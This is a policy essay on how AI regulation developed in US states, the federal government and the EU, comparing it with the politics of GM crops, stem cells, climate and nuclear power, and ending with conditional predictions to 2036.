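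## The lawmaking record on AI

American states began regulating AI before most voters had an opinion about it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined laws from 2019 to 2022 to find out what makes a new issue partisan. They also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied.

The legislators mostly agreed that AI needed attention. Some 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. They disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The gap between the parties also varied by use. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed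 the benefits, while on self-driving cars the figures were 28% and 31%.

### What made a bill partisan

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers": how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders take part, and which policy area the bill falls into.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment shows how the definition of a problem can shape a law. Some courts use software to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was theoretical. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept a requirement to make their documents public, and passed the bill unanimously.

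In Illinois, Republican opposition depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment as a burden on business, although it had no enforcement provisions.

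Colorado passed two laws on AI after hearing from very different witnesses. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed or sought major changes to a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A 2022 bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools was arguably stricter, yet it won some Republican votes. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of it, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, testified against it.

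The 2022 bill also benefited from its policy area. It covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it simply as a bill about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". It resembles the search for a favourable venue that Baumgartner and Jones described, except that campaigners choose a bill's policy area as well as the body that decides on it.

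Businesses sometimes supported regulation. The trade association for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho law because software that let more defendants go home without bail threatened its members' income. Listening to business could therefore lead Republican lawmakers to support a rule on AI.

### A narrowing window

Jacobson and colleagues think early AI bills attracted both parties because neither was yet identified with the issue, developers had little lobbying experience, and most bills required only notice or disclosure. They think agreement became harder as AI became tied to existing partisan disputes, companies coordinated their lobbying, and bills began to impose heavier duties. Some of the early consensus may also have been illusory, since a Republican could vote for a notice requirement to head off stronger rules while a Democrat voted for it as a first step towards them.

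The survey is weak support for this. Fewer than 2% of the legislators replied, none of them from California or Texas, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey would usually have missed a real gap of ten percentage points, so "no significant difference" between the parties is not good evidence that they agreed.

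The case studies provide better evidence of how conflict starts than of whether it was increasing. All four cover bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict. Illinois became more divided between 2019 and 2021, but Colorado went from a party-line vote to a partly bipartisan one. Most of the evidence for a narrowing window has to come from after 2022.

### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

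The most ambitious state laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it. Newsom then convened an expert group to propose an alternative, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

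The replacement, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records how support for the bill changed. The state Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven of the ten Republicans must have voted for it. At that point the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. The Assembly added the main duties on developers that summer, and the Senate approved the new version by 29 to 8 in September. The Assembly vote was 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting and only four Assembly Republicans in favour.

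This is the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues describe, in which Republicans withdraw support as the rules become heavier. But the four Republicans on the Assembly's privacy committee did not all oppose the bill. One voted for it, one voted against it and two did not vote, according to the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025).

New York fits the theory less well. Its RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing about $1 billion in damage, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The state Senate still passed it 58 to 1, and two Republicans cosponsored it, according to PRIA's legislation-tracking page *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. At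 least 17 of the Senate's 22 Republicans must have voted yes.

The main resistance in New York came later, from Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat. Before signing the bill that December, she got legislators to agree to bring it closer to California's law and to cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, a Democratic governor vetoed or weakened the strictest bill that Democratic legislators had passed.

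### Colorado retreats

Colorado had gone further than either state in one respect. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

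In a special session in August 2025, the legislature failed to agree on a revision and postponed the law until the end of June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies more on telling people when an automated system is involved and giving them an explanation.

Colorado therefore repealed its first AI law before any company had to comply with it. No regulator had built up a staff or a body of decisions around the law, and firms that had delayed their preparations lost nothing. Such a law is much easier to undo than Europe's GM rules were after a decade of use.

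### Attempts to override the states

Companies facing different AI rules in different states wanted Congress to replace those rules with a single national set. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Only Republicans voted for the bill, though it also contained tax cuts and many other measures. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision, as Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had proposed. Many Republican governors and state legislators supported the removal because they wanted to protect their own states' AI laws.

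Republican leaders tried again within months, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed to get the ban into that year's defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

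A more bipartisan attempt came in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The dispute continued into late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported the privacy group's argument that neither a president nor an agency could erase those laws.

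### The federal government takes control of releases

While trying to stop the states from regulating AI, the Trump administration began to control the most advanced models itself. Yet within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump counted the requirement among Biden's most "radical practices".

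The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit models for review before release. The review could last up to 30 days. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days. It describes the order as a win for officials worried about safety over those who wanted faster development.

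The order ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and its publicly available version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all users, including Americans, and could not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

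The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank strongly critical of Trump, calls the result licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both object to government power over releases without published rules, but not to all such power. The Center for American Progress also objects to who holds it.

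Some observers thought officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The company had tried to limit military uses of its models, and the Defense Department was fighting in court to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were punishing a company they disliked more than responding to a dangerous model. A grudge may explain how harshly they treated Anthropic, but it does not explain why they also held back a model made by OpenAI, which had a contract with the same department.

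Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order was not a change of course, because the administration had always preferred broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. This fairly describes the administration's methods, but its aims did change. In January 2025 it dropped even the requirement to report test results, and by June 2026 it was deciding who could use a finished product.

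The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare. Companies therefore could not know in advance what the government would accept, and the public could not tell whether it treated all companies equally.

### Campaign money and the November results

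AI companies and investors tried to influence who would write the next set of rules, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the aims of the two rival networks that did most of the spending. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

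So the money did not divide by party, and the most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. The networks spent more than $20 million for or against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, with about two-thirds of it supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a Congress more favourable to its views.

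The networks were more cautious afterwards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they had spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

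AI groups spent $79 million on congressional races. Their record is hard to separate from that of the cryptocurrency industry, which used the same methods and spent about twice as much. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the two industries together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and many would have lost regardless of which industry backed them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more weight to anger over data centres, which helped shape some key races.

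The local votes are better evidence of that anger because they were only about data centres. On election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Such measures reach the ballot mainly where opposition is already strong, so the result overstates opposition in a typical town. Still, opposition held up when people voted on a specific proposal, unlike support for GM labels in California in 2012.

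### The EU's AI Act

The European Union passed a general law before either American party had settled on a position. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August. The law sorts AI mainly by what people use it for:

| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people by their social behaviour; building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet | Banned |
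| High risk | Systems that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or mark exams; safety parts of medical devices | Risk management, documentation and human oversight before sale and afterwards |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots; realistic fake images and video | People must be told that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | No new duties |

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, since a single model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the law, and they added separate rules for such models. All developers of these models must document how they made them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could cause large-scale harm, and its developer must also test it for serious risks and report incidents. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding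 rules of this kind in late 2023, partly to protect their own AI companies.

The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and industry and several governments wanted more time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law and make Europe more competitive.

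Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments settled the terms in May 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They also reduced paperwork for some smaller companies and limited the overlap with existing law on machinery, but added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The four categories and the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place.

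### Compared with the split over GM crops

Europe has a dedicated statute for AI and the United States mostly applies older powers, as they did with GM crops after 1990. But the two sides have since handled AI quite differently from GM crops.

| Regime | Legal basis | How soon it changed course |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GM crops | A 1990 directive triggered by the method of production | Governments stopped approvals after nine years and tightened the law after eleven |
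| US, GM crops | A 1986 White House policy that applied existing laws | No reversal; agencies mostly loosened their rules further |
| EU, AI | A 2024 statute triggered mostly by use | The Commission proposed a delay after 15 months |
| US, AI | Executive orders and export controls, alongside state laws | Trump revoked Biden's order after 15 months, then took control of releases 17 months later |

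Europe and the United States have each moved some way towards the other on AI, whereas on crops each moved further in its original direction. Europe postponed its strictest AI duties before they applied, and in June 2026 the American government took a leading model off the market.

The AI Act also differs from European crop law in what triggers regulation. European crop law regulates plants according to how they were made, so every new method raised the question of whether the old definition covered it. The AI Act mostly regulates systems according to their purpose, so a new way of building AI would not change how the law treats software that ranks job applicants. Its threshold for general-purpose models is the exception because it depends on how much computation was used to train them. Developers may find ways to build equally capable models with less computation, but the Commission can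 adjust the threshold without a new law.

A statute still protects the European rules from sudden change. The Parliament and the governments needed about six months to agree on a delay, and they would find it harder to abolish the high-risk category. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, and a later president could abandon the present framework as quickly. American crop policy also began in the White House, but the agencies then published detailed rules under laws passed by Congress, and courts could hold the agencies to those rules. Companies and judges have much less to rely on with the AI framework, which is unpublished.

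### Where the parties divide

The clearest party division in American AI law is over discrimination. It led to Colorado's party-line vote in 2021 and the first Republican opposition in Illinois. This division is part of an older argument about race and business. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), found that party alignments help explain which states pass consumer protection laws on AI and which pass laws to promote the industry. The parties also differ over how much expertise and authority the federal government should have, although a Republican administration has now claimed more authority over AI releases than Biden did.

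Rules for frontier models divide each party internally. Democratic legislators have generally wanted stricter rules than Democratic governors with technology companies in their states. Among Republicans, the White House disagrees with the states and is itself divided. Overriding state AI laws has caused conflict both between and within the parties. Republican leaders proposed it and most Democrats opposed it, but Senate Republicans voted almost unanimously to remove the proposed ten-year ban on such laws.

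Republicans and Democrats hardly disagree on some subjects. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The Senate had already approved it without opposition. Limits on data centres have support from both parties in most state legislatures, according to WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026). In that report, the political scientist David Primo says that big technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". Conservatives and progressives may want those limits for different reasons, but a town council can refuse a building permit without choosing between those reasons.

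## How far the biotechnology record predicts AI governance

People were comparing AI with biotechnology years before ChatGPT. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard wrote about the parallel that year, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Other writers have since used the biotechnology record to predict how the public will react to AI and whether anyone could pause its development.

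### Predictions drawn from GM crops

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* begins with a description of genetic modification that could easily be of AI. American companies, helped by government research money, bring to market a technology long familiar from science fiction. Most scientists and officials think its products are safe, but some commentators warn of a planet-wide catastrophe. Grotto calls the history of genetic modification a "precautionary tale" for AI. The two technologies did start out in similar circumstances, but that does not show which of the shared features caused the trouble over GM crops. AI also differs in that its researchers disagree about how dangerous it is.

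Ngaire Woods (2026), in The Manila Times, argues that trust is the deciding factor. Woods cites surveys in which 37% of Americans thought GM food safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020. The two figures are not comparable, because the later survey let people say they did not know enough to answer, and about a third did. Woods also argues that people who distrust their government take their opinions from groups they identify with, which can turn distrust into party conflict. This happened with Covid vaccines, but Americans came to distrust GM food without dividing by party, so distrust alone does not seem to be enough to cause party conflict.

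*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) draws a more hopeful lesson for campaigners. It responds to Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive who had written that societies never manage to refuse general-purpose technologies for long. Harrison looked for technologies with backers and reasons for restraint similar to AI's, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. For Europe's halt on GM approvals, the estimate was 30 to 50 percentage points, which would mean a rise from, for example, 20% without protests to 50–70% with them.

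These figures are informed guesses. Harrison studied the GM dispute in depth but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases, and he discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. The GM halt is also a poor model for an AI pause in one important respect, because it kept new crops out of Europe while farmers elsewhere planted more of them every year. People who fear a catastrophe from AI would gain little from a pause on one continent.

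### Asilomar and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading laboratory stopped. The biologists' 1974 request for a pause was far more successful, and Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point to a difference in timing. The biologists paused their experiments and then met to write rules. AI researchers and executives wrote 23 voluntary principles in 2017, and the call for a pause came six years later, when companies were already selling the technology.

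In RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Michael Vermeer (2024) argues that the biologists succeeded with recombinant DNA because they were a small group who agreed on the main risks and kept to technical questions. Scientists later failed to agree on a moratorium on editing human embryos, an issue that raised ethical questions and involved more people. Vermeer expects an AI moratorium to fail without agreement on the risks, though a serious accident might produce that agreement. He also argues that AI differs from recombinant DNA because it has military uses. American policymakers saw no military use for recombinant DNA in 1975, but the Soviet Union was already planning to use the methods in weapons.

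The biologists were also lucky that news of a patent application did not get out. A few weeks before the 1975 meeting, Paul Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had applied to patent a key method. Matthew Cobb, writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, thinks the scientists' rules would have looked self-serving if the application had become public. AI companies' financial stake, by contrast, is already widely known.

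Even organisers of the original meeting came to doubt that others could copy it. Blue and Hogan describe a gathering in 2000 at which several organisers agreed that the model was out of date. Commercial interests had grown, and the dispute over GM food had shown that scientists' assurances about containment no longer satisfied the public. In 2008 Berg wrote that a conference seeking consensus on such contentious subjects would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

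In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that learning why an old policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The 1974 moratorium is useful in this way because it shows what an AI pause would need. Predicting how AI governance will develop also requires some idea of how often early alarm has lasting effects.

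### The cases people remember

GM crops come to mind as a precedent for AI because the dispute over them lasted. Suppose 30 technologies had alarmed people early on and three of them faced strict rules for decades. Someone who studied only those three would conclude that early alarm always leads to lasting rules, when it did so in only three cases of 30. Nobody has compiled a full list of technologies that caused early alarm, so the actual rate is unknown.

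Harrison chose cases in which protest might have worked. This is a fair way to test the claim that societies never reject a technology, since one good counterexample refutes it, but it cannot show how often protest succeeds. Selecting cases can also hide successful opposition. Few people remember the "terminator" crops with sterile seeds, because no company ever sold them.

James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a random sample of 100 risks. The most common pattern was no change in relative strictness, which suggests that the split over GM crops was unusual.

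### Four other technologies

Nanotechnology is a useful test because people predicted a backlash before the outcome was known. By 2003 ETC Group was calling for a moratorium, and British officials feared another GM dispute. In March 2006, about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew it, and investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles. The beef crisis had hurt GM food despite being just as unrelated to genetic modification, but the nanotechnology scare soon faded. Since 2013 the EU has required the word "nano" in cosmetics ingredient lists, and people still buy sunscreens labelled this way. One likely reason the backlash didn't last is that "nanotechnology" covers coatings, computer chips and creams that have little in common, so campaigners had no single product to attack.

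Embryonic stem cell research became a party issue in 2004. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, report that party had no significant effect on Americans' views between 2001 and 2003, when Republican leaders disagreed among themselves. In 2004 John Kerry's presidential campaign used the issue to attract moderate Republicans. Researchers interviewed 425 voters in September and again after a debate in October, and the share who knew that Kerry supported funding the research rose from 43% to 68%. From then on, party strongly predicted people's views. Conservatives had also tied the research to abortion. The health policy professor Robert Blendon told MIT Technology Review for *Making Political Sense of Stem Cells* that the public would have seen "another biological debate" if these groups had not been fighting over it.

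President Obama lifted the limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2009, and Donald Trump's first administration left his policy in place. Opinion remained divided by party. While George W. Bush was president, Gallup found that 72% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought the research morally acceptable. In May 2026 it was still among the issues with party gaps of 24 to 38 points, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. So a party split in opinion can last for two decades without the law changing at every election.

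American climate law also came to depend on which party held power. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that exempted developing countries, and Republican and Democratic voters were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 percentage points. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Congress passed a large clean energy law in 2022 with only Democratic votes and repealed much of it in 2025 with only Republican ones.

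Opposition to nuclear power lasted for decades and then eased. Gallup found a majority against nuclear energy in 2016, but about six in ten in favour by 2025, and in 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to speed up the licensing of reactors. Concern about climate change and energy supplies had given people new reasons to want them. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns that AI could follow nuclear power, but it overstates the effect of the 1970s protests when it says they "effectively destroyed" nuclear power in America. Reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and utilities were cancelling orders because of rising costs before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

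German nuclear law did not follow public opinion in the same way. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors. It shut the last three in April 2023, when a poll found that most Germans thought closing them was a mistake. Years earlier, the operators had stopped planning for the plants' future. This is a clearer example of lock-in than anything in the GM record.

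Stem cells and climate change became partisan after national leaders took opposite sides and tied each issue to an older argument, abortion for stem cells and the regulation of industry for climate change. American leaders never did this with GM food or nanotechnology. Nuclear power and GM crops met lasting opposition where people had something specific to refuse, such as a nearby reactor or GM soya in their food. Opposition to nuclear power eased as doing without it became more costly, while avoiding GM food never cost European shoppers much. These explanations fit the cases, but with so few cases, other explanations could fit too.

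### AI compared with biotechnology

The table compares AI with the biotechnology cases on eight features that could affect how strictly governments regulate it.

| Feature | Biotechnology | AI | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass personal use before regulation | Shoppers ate GM soya without choosing to | Many people choose to use chatbots | A general ban is less likely | Moderate |
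| Visible benefits | Clear in medicine, slight in food | Clear to many users, less so to people who lose work | Lighter rules for personal and medical uses | Fairly strong |
| Substitutes | Supermarkets could easily buy ordinary soya | Easy to find for an illustration, hard for a firm whose rivals use AI | Some buyers drop AI, most do not | Strong for food, weak for AI |
| Military and economic rivalry | Slight for GM crops | Intense between the US and China | A pause is less likely and security controls more likely | Moderate |
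| Concentrated firms | A few seed companies | A few developers of the best models | Unclear | Weak |
| Local sites to oppose | Trial fields | Data centres | Local restrictions | Strong |
| Speed of change | The main GM traits hardly changed in 20 years | Leading models change within months | Detailed rules soon need revision | Weak |
| Developers who warn of catastrophe | Biologists in 1974, but not seed companies | Heads of several leading companies | Some regulation; effect on stigma unclear | Weak |

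Personal use of AI has not prevented worry about it. Woods points out that Americans' concern about AI has risen even faster than their use of chatbots. People also encounter AI involuntarily when an employer or lender uses it to judge them. If involuntary exposure mattered as much for GM food as Ron Herring thinks, these uses are the most likely to stay under strict rules. The EU and Colorado both began by regulating them.

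The availability of substitutes may matter most. European supermarkets did more than any law to remove GM food from shops, and they could do this because they had non-GM food to sell instead. AI has no similar gatekeeper. A publisher or games company can promise customers that people made its pictures, so stigma may well discourage the use of AI there. A bank that stopped using AI to detect fraud would lose money, and few of its customers would notice the change.

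Rivalry makes a pause harder but does not rule out restraint. Harrison cites protests in Kazakhstan that forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. But he estimates that protest made Kazakhstan only 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to give up its nuclear weapons later. Rivalry also gives security agencies a reason to take control, as American officials did with AI models in June 2026.

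Such control may not last either. The US government once treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. According to Vermeer, this worked while few businesses needed encryption. When banks and online shops came to depend on it, American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical 1996 report. AI models are also software and easy to copy, but training the best ones takes many specialised chips, which governments can track more easily.

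The concentration of AI development in a few firms could lead to more regulation or less. Officials need to deal with only a handful of companies, and campaigners have obvious opponents, as they did with Monsanto. But the same companies can afford to spend heavily on elections.

Rapid change makes it harder to choose the right moment to regulate. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to redirect before anyone knows its effects and hard to redirect once they are clear. Cobb thinks so much money depends on AI that governments can no longer easily restrict it. But early AI rules can be easy to reverse, as Colorado showed when it repealed its first AI law before the law took effect.

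The only close precedent for warnings from developers is the biologists' warning, and it is ambiguous. It led to rules that the biologists largely wrote themselves, but also to hearings in Congress and a moratorium in Cambridge. In March 1977, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. Berg had stopped his own experiments, whereas AI executives who warn of extinction continue to build more powerful models, so people may find their warnings less sincere.

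### Four conditional predictions

In these predictions, "lasting" means still present in 2036. The percentages are judgements based on a handful of cases.

Whether American opinion on AI splits lastingly by party depends mainly on politicians. If the 2028 presidential candidates take clearly opposed positions on AI, voters will probably follow them, as they did on stem cells, and the chance of a lasting split is perhaps 70%. If both parties stay internally divided, GM food is the better precedent and the chance is closer to 30%. The party gap in worry about AI that opened after mid-2025 is too recent to show whether a split will last, especially since Republicans were the more worried party in 2023. The prediction that voters will follow the candidates would look wrong if the candidates took opposite sides and, a few years later, Democrats and Republicans were still within ten points of each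 other on whether AI does more harm than good.

American law could divide by party even if public opinion does not, because a party in power can pass a law without the other's votes and its opponents can then repeal it. Climate policy is the closest precedent. A lasting split is most likely over rules against discrimination by AI, where state legislators have already voted along party lines. The chance is about 65% if Congress leaves the subject to the states. For rules on the most capable models, the chance is closer to 30%, since officials in both parties have wanted some control over them. The 65% estimate would look too high if a Republican legislature imposed a general duty to prevent discrimination by AI. A new president scrapping government review of the most capable models with only their own party's support would suggest that 30% is too low.

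Europe and the United States will very probably still have different kinds of AI law in 2036. It is much less likely, perhaps 15%, that people on one side of the Atlantic will go without AI products that are common on the other, as happened with GM crops. European supermarkets gave up GM ingredients at little cost, but giving up AI would be expensive for European companies. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but the service was back within about a month, whereas Austria's ban on GM maize lasted for years. A split in products would be more likely if European firms could offer equally good models of their own, or if the US government kept the best American models from foreigners, as it briefly did in June 2026. The clearest evidence against this prediction would be a series of leading models that were still unavailable in Europe a year after their American release.

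Lasting local resistance to data centres is the safest of the four predictions, at about 85% if companies keep building at anything like the present rate. A data centre gives people something nearby to oppose, whether they are worried about jobs, electricity bills or the wealth of technology companies. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists all three among the causes of the backlash. Local governments can also refuse permits. Local opposition blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and developers cancelled a record 20 more in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch in Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*.

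Nuclear power is the closest precedent for the resistance to data centres. California banned new reactors in 1976 until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban was still in force almost half a century later. However, several other states repealed similar bans between 2016 and 2023, and data centres carry no risk of a meltdown. Resistance to them could last for many years, but it could do more to move data centres than to slow AI, because companies can build in towns that want the tax revenue. This prediction would probably be wrong if towns began to lift their restrictions once developers paid for their own power and water, since that would mean the resistance was mostly about costs.
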